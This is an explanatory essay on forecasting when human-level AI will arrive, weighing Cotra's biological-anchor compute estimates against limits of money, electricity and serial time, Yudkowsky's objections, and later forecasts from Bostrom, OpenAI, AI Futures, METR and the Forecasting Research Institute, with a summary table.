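Companies can't keep nearly quadrupling their spending each year. Cotra projected that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost about $1 billion, and she assumed that nobody would pay more than 1% of the largest economy's annual output, which is now about $300 billion for the United States. At the current growth rate, spending would reach that limit in a little over four years, or around 2030. After that, the largest run could grow only about 36% a year, as chips get cheaper and the economy expands. The last column of the table uses these assumptions,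 which push the full evolution anchor into the next century.

Even that column assumes that the price of computation falls indefinitely. Cotra expected it to level off after falling by a factor of a million, at about 10²³ FLOP per dollar. If the American economy grows at 3% a year, 1% of its output in 2100 would then buy about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. A search 100,000 times as efficient as evolution would need 10³⁶ FLOP, so even that search would not be affordable this century.

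Electricity sets a harder limit than money. A modern AI chip does roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule, and the world generates about 10²⁰ joules of electricity a year, enough for 10³² FLOP. At present efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take a billion years' worth of the world's electricity.

Better chips would help, but not enough. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even with perfect chips, the world's electricity output for a year could therefore power only about 4 × 10⁴⁰ erasures. If each FLOP needs 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil supposed, then 10⁴¹ FLOP would take hundreds or thousands of years of the world's present output. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory escape the limit, but nobody has built a practical one. The machine extrapolated for 2046 would therefore need either an enormous expansion in power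 generation or a different kind of computer.

A search needing 10³¹ FLOP would use about 10% of the world's annual electricity on present chips, or 1% on chips ten times as efficient. That would be a vast project, but it is physically possible. Whether evolution's example helps to predict a date therefore depends on whether a search can be about ten orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution was.

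Extra computers also can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Each generation of animals depends on the one before, and each moment of an animal's life depends on the previous moment. A billion years contains about 3 × 10¹⁹ milliseconds. If a program updates every neuron once per simulated millisecond, and each update takes a billionth of a second, a faithful rerun would take about 1,000 years on any number of chips. Cotra's figure for a nematode would allow only about 33 updates per simulated second, at one operation per update. Even at that rate, the rerun would take more than 30 years. In practice, the updates would be slower, because chips need time to exchange data.

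A designed search can shorten this by giving its candidates short lives, or by skipping long periods of history when nothing relevant to intelligence happened. But short lives, like early tests, may lead the search to reject good candidates that learn slowly. Two searches that each use 10³¹ FLOP could therefore take very different amounts of time, depending on how much of the work they can do in parallel.

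### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this whole way of forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post on the same blog, quotes his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* at length. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.)

Yudkowsky points out that a human brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would infer that the first AGI will use 20 watts, or that it should have arrived when computers could first draw that much power. Computers and brains obviously use energy in different ways. He thinks they use computation in equally different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy. He argues that people who understand neither brains nor future AI can't learn about either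 by comparing them.

Yudkowsky cited Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for 2010 by working out when computers would match the brain's speed. Computers reached the speed he had estimated in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec hadn't known what he was leaving out, and that a forecaster in 2020 might also be leaving something out without knowing it.

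Yudkowsky's second complaint was that Cotra's model overlooked how new methods can make new results possible, as well as reducing the computation needed for old ones. The model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years. Yudkowsky applied this rate to the past. It implied that methods had become about fifty times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 methods and fifty times the computing power should have been able to reproduce any result of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because in 2006 people could barely train a network with more than a few layers.

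Some of the replies used chess, where old programs can be tested on new machines. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, said that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousand times, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But he added that methods matter more if the goal is to match a program from 2015, because the old methods basically can't do that with any amount of computing power. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that extra computation improves each method only up to a limit, and that new methods mainly raise that limit.

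Shulman, another commenter, argued that even the new ideas depend heavily on hardware. Researchers try more things when they have more computing power, and some methods only look worthwhile on large machines. If he is right, measuring computation is a reasonable way to forecast progress in methods too, although it can't predict any particular discovery.

### A loose upper bound

Cotra's best defence is that the evolution anchor doesn't have to describe how people will build AI. She treats computation and understanding as partly interchangeable. Someone who understands nothing about minds could rerun evolution with enough computation, and every bit of understanding reduces the computation needed. On this view, 10⁴¹ FLOP is a loose upper bound, and Yudkowsky's cleverer methods are reasons to expect a lower total.

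Her claim about 2020 methods was also fairly modest. Ahuja and Schmidt quote her as saying that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying if they had an amount of computation somewhere between that of one human lifetime and that of all of evolution. That range spans 17 orders of magnitude, so the amount needed remains very uncertain.

The defence works against Yudkowsky's argument about watts, because an upper bound only has to describe one method that would succeed, even if better methods exist. But the bound doesn't support the middle of Cotra's distribution, where most of the probability lies, because 10³³ FLOP could be too little even though rerunning evolution would be enough.

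Even if the bound holds, it is little help in predicting when people will have a program equivalent to a human mind. The search would then be sure to work, but its 10⁴¹ operations would need centuries of the world's electricity, so nobody can perform them in the foreseeable future.

Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, but his objection makes that harder to justify. If biological totals are uninformative, the right method could as easily need more computation than she thought as less. He answered that researchers look for shortcuts, so if today's methods would take until the 2050s, somebody will probably find better ones first. This is a fair point about any forecast that considers only one route, but it assumes that the shortcuts exist and aren't too hard to find. Moravec's forecast, for example, was too early.

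### What went wrong with the 2052 forecast

Cotra's median now seems too late to many people, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040 herself. Astral Codex Ten attributes the late date mainly to her estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training. She based that estimate mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate because image classification was a narrow task with a clear score, and noted that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

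According to the retrospective, training for leading AI systems became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected a gain of about 30%. Together with larger training runs, this made "effective" computing power grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

John Crox, who checked a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, put the newer growth rates into it and got AGI in 2030. Earlier, Astral Codex Ten had changed many of Cotra's other settings at once, including the weights on the anchors, economic growth and maximum spending. This moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. So the date depends less on the biological totals than on ordinary growth rates, which people can measure.

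The retrospective counts this as a success for Cotra's approach, since correcting one or two inputs brings the forecast into line with current opinion. But that agreement is weak confirmation, because nobody has yet built the system the forecast is about. The growth rates are now much better known, but the total compute needed for training is as uncertain as before.

Applying the 10.7-fold rate to the evolution anchor would also be a mistake. It would bring the date forward to about 2039, but the efficiency gains come from training neural networks with gradient descent, mostly on text, and may do nothing for a search that has to evolve its learning programs. Cotra expected this anchor's compute requirement to fall by only about five orders of magnitude by 2100.

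### Forecasts that don't start from evolution

Most forecasters don't try to count evolution's operations. Turing, for instance, estimated that sixty programmers could write a mind by hand in fifty years. Later forecasts differ as much in their definitions of success as in their dates.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. By superintelligence he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, a higher standard than human equivalence. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He expected the software to come from neuroscience, and made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 people would know enough about the brain's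 learning rules and initial wiring to copy its principles.

Bostrom's hardware forecast was very accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by 2005, and El Capitan is well past 10¹⁷. His software forecast was wrong. He thought backpropagation worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, and looked to biology for something better. Today's most capable systems are trained by backpropagation on a scale he didn't foresee, with little help from neuroscience. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only meant to present the case for an early date, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

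*Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a much closer date, March 2028, as OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. Meeting the target wouldn't require the system to match people at anything besides AI research. The date is a goal rather than a forecast, and the company doesn't give a probability of meeting it.

The forecasting group AI Futures uses a different threshold, the point at which AI systems could begin to improve themselves in earnest. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that systems would need to handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, who work on the group's forecasts, estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

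These figures allow a rough extrapolation. METR estimated in the spring of 2026 that the best system it had tested could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Getting from 16 hours to three working weeks takes about three doublings, which would happen by spring 2027, and getting to three months takes about five, which would happen by early 2028. METR did not make this forecast, and it is fragile. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and completing well-defined tasks half the time is not the same as running a research project. Even if the dates are right, they mark only the start of a process that might lead to a human-equivalent program.

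The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) has the latest dates and the most demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, their median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events, was 2047.

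The assumption matters because the remaining 20% of the probability is that success comes after 2100 or never. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on AI tests. That suggests earlier dates, though tests are often easier than jobs. Under this definition, success would be delayed if AI systems lagged behind the best people in even one occupation.

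So forecasts of 2028 and 2050 need not contradict each other. An automated AI researcher could exist for years before any program matched people in every kind of mental work. The 2050 forecast uses the standard closest to human equivalence, although that standard is well above the average professional's performance.

Yudkowsky mentions a joke called Platt's law, which says that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median estimate was 32 years away when she published it, and the institute's experts now estimate 24 years. These may be careful estimates that happen to agree, or forecasters may prefer dates that are soon enough to interest people but distant enough to spare them the embarrassment of being proved wrong.

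| Estimate | Method | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, recalculated | Count neurons over a billion years | The search simulates them all, at 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s each | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |
| Cotra, evolution anchor | Count ancestors over 10¹⁶ seconds | The average ancestor computed like a nematode | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Convert sunlight into FLOP | Life computed no more efficiently than a human body | At most 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
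| Cotra, genome anchor | Search over short programs | People can search far more efficiently than evolution | 10³³ FLOP |
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | Count a brain's computation up to age 32 | Training is nearly as efficient as growing up | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Evolution anchor, extrapolated | Fivefold growth in the largest run | Growth continues despite limits on money and power | About 2046 |
| The same, with a search 10¹⁰ times as efficient | Fivefold growth in the largest run | Somebody finds such a search | About 2031 |
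| Cotra, all anchors | Weighted average, with falling costs | Computation is the main obstacle | 50% by 2052 |
| Crox's update of Davidson's model | Similar, with newer growth rates | Recent growth continues | 2030 |
| Bostrom | Brain-speed hardware plus neuroscience | People learn the brain's principles by about 2012 | A case for superintelligence by 2033 |
| OpenAI | Company target | Only AI research has to be automated | March 2028 |
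| AI Futures figures, extrapolated | Doubling of task length | Tasks of weeks to months are enough for self-improvement to begin | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Survey of experts | AGI arrives before 2100 and beats strong professionals at all mainly non-physical work | Median of 2050 |
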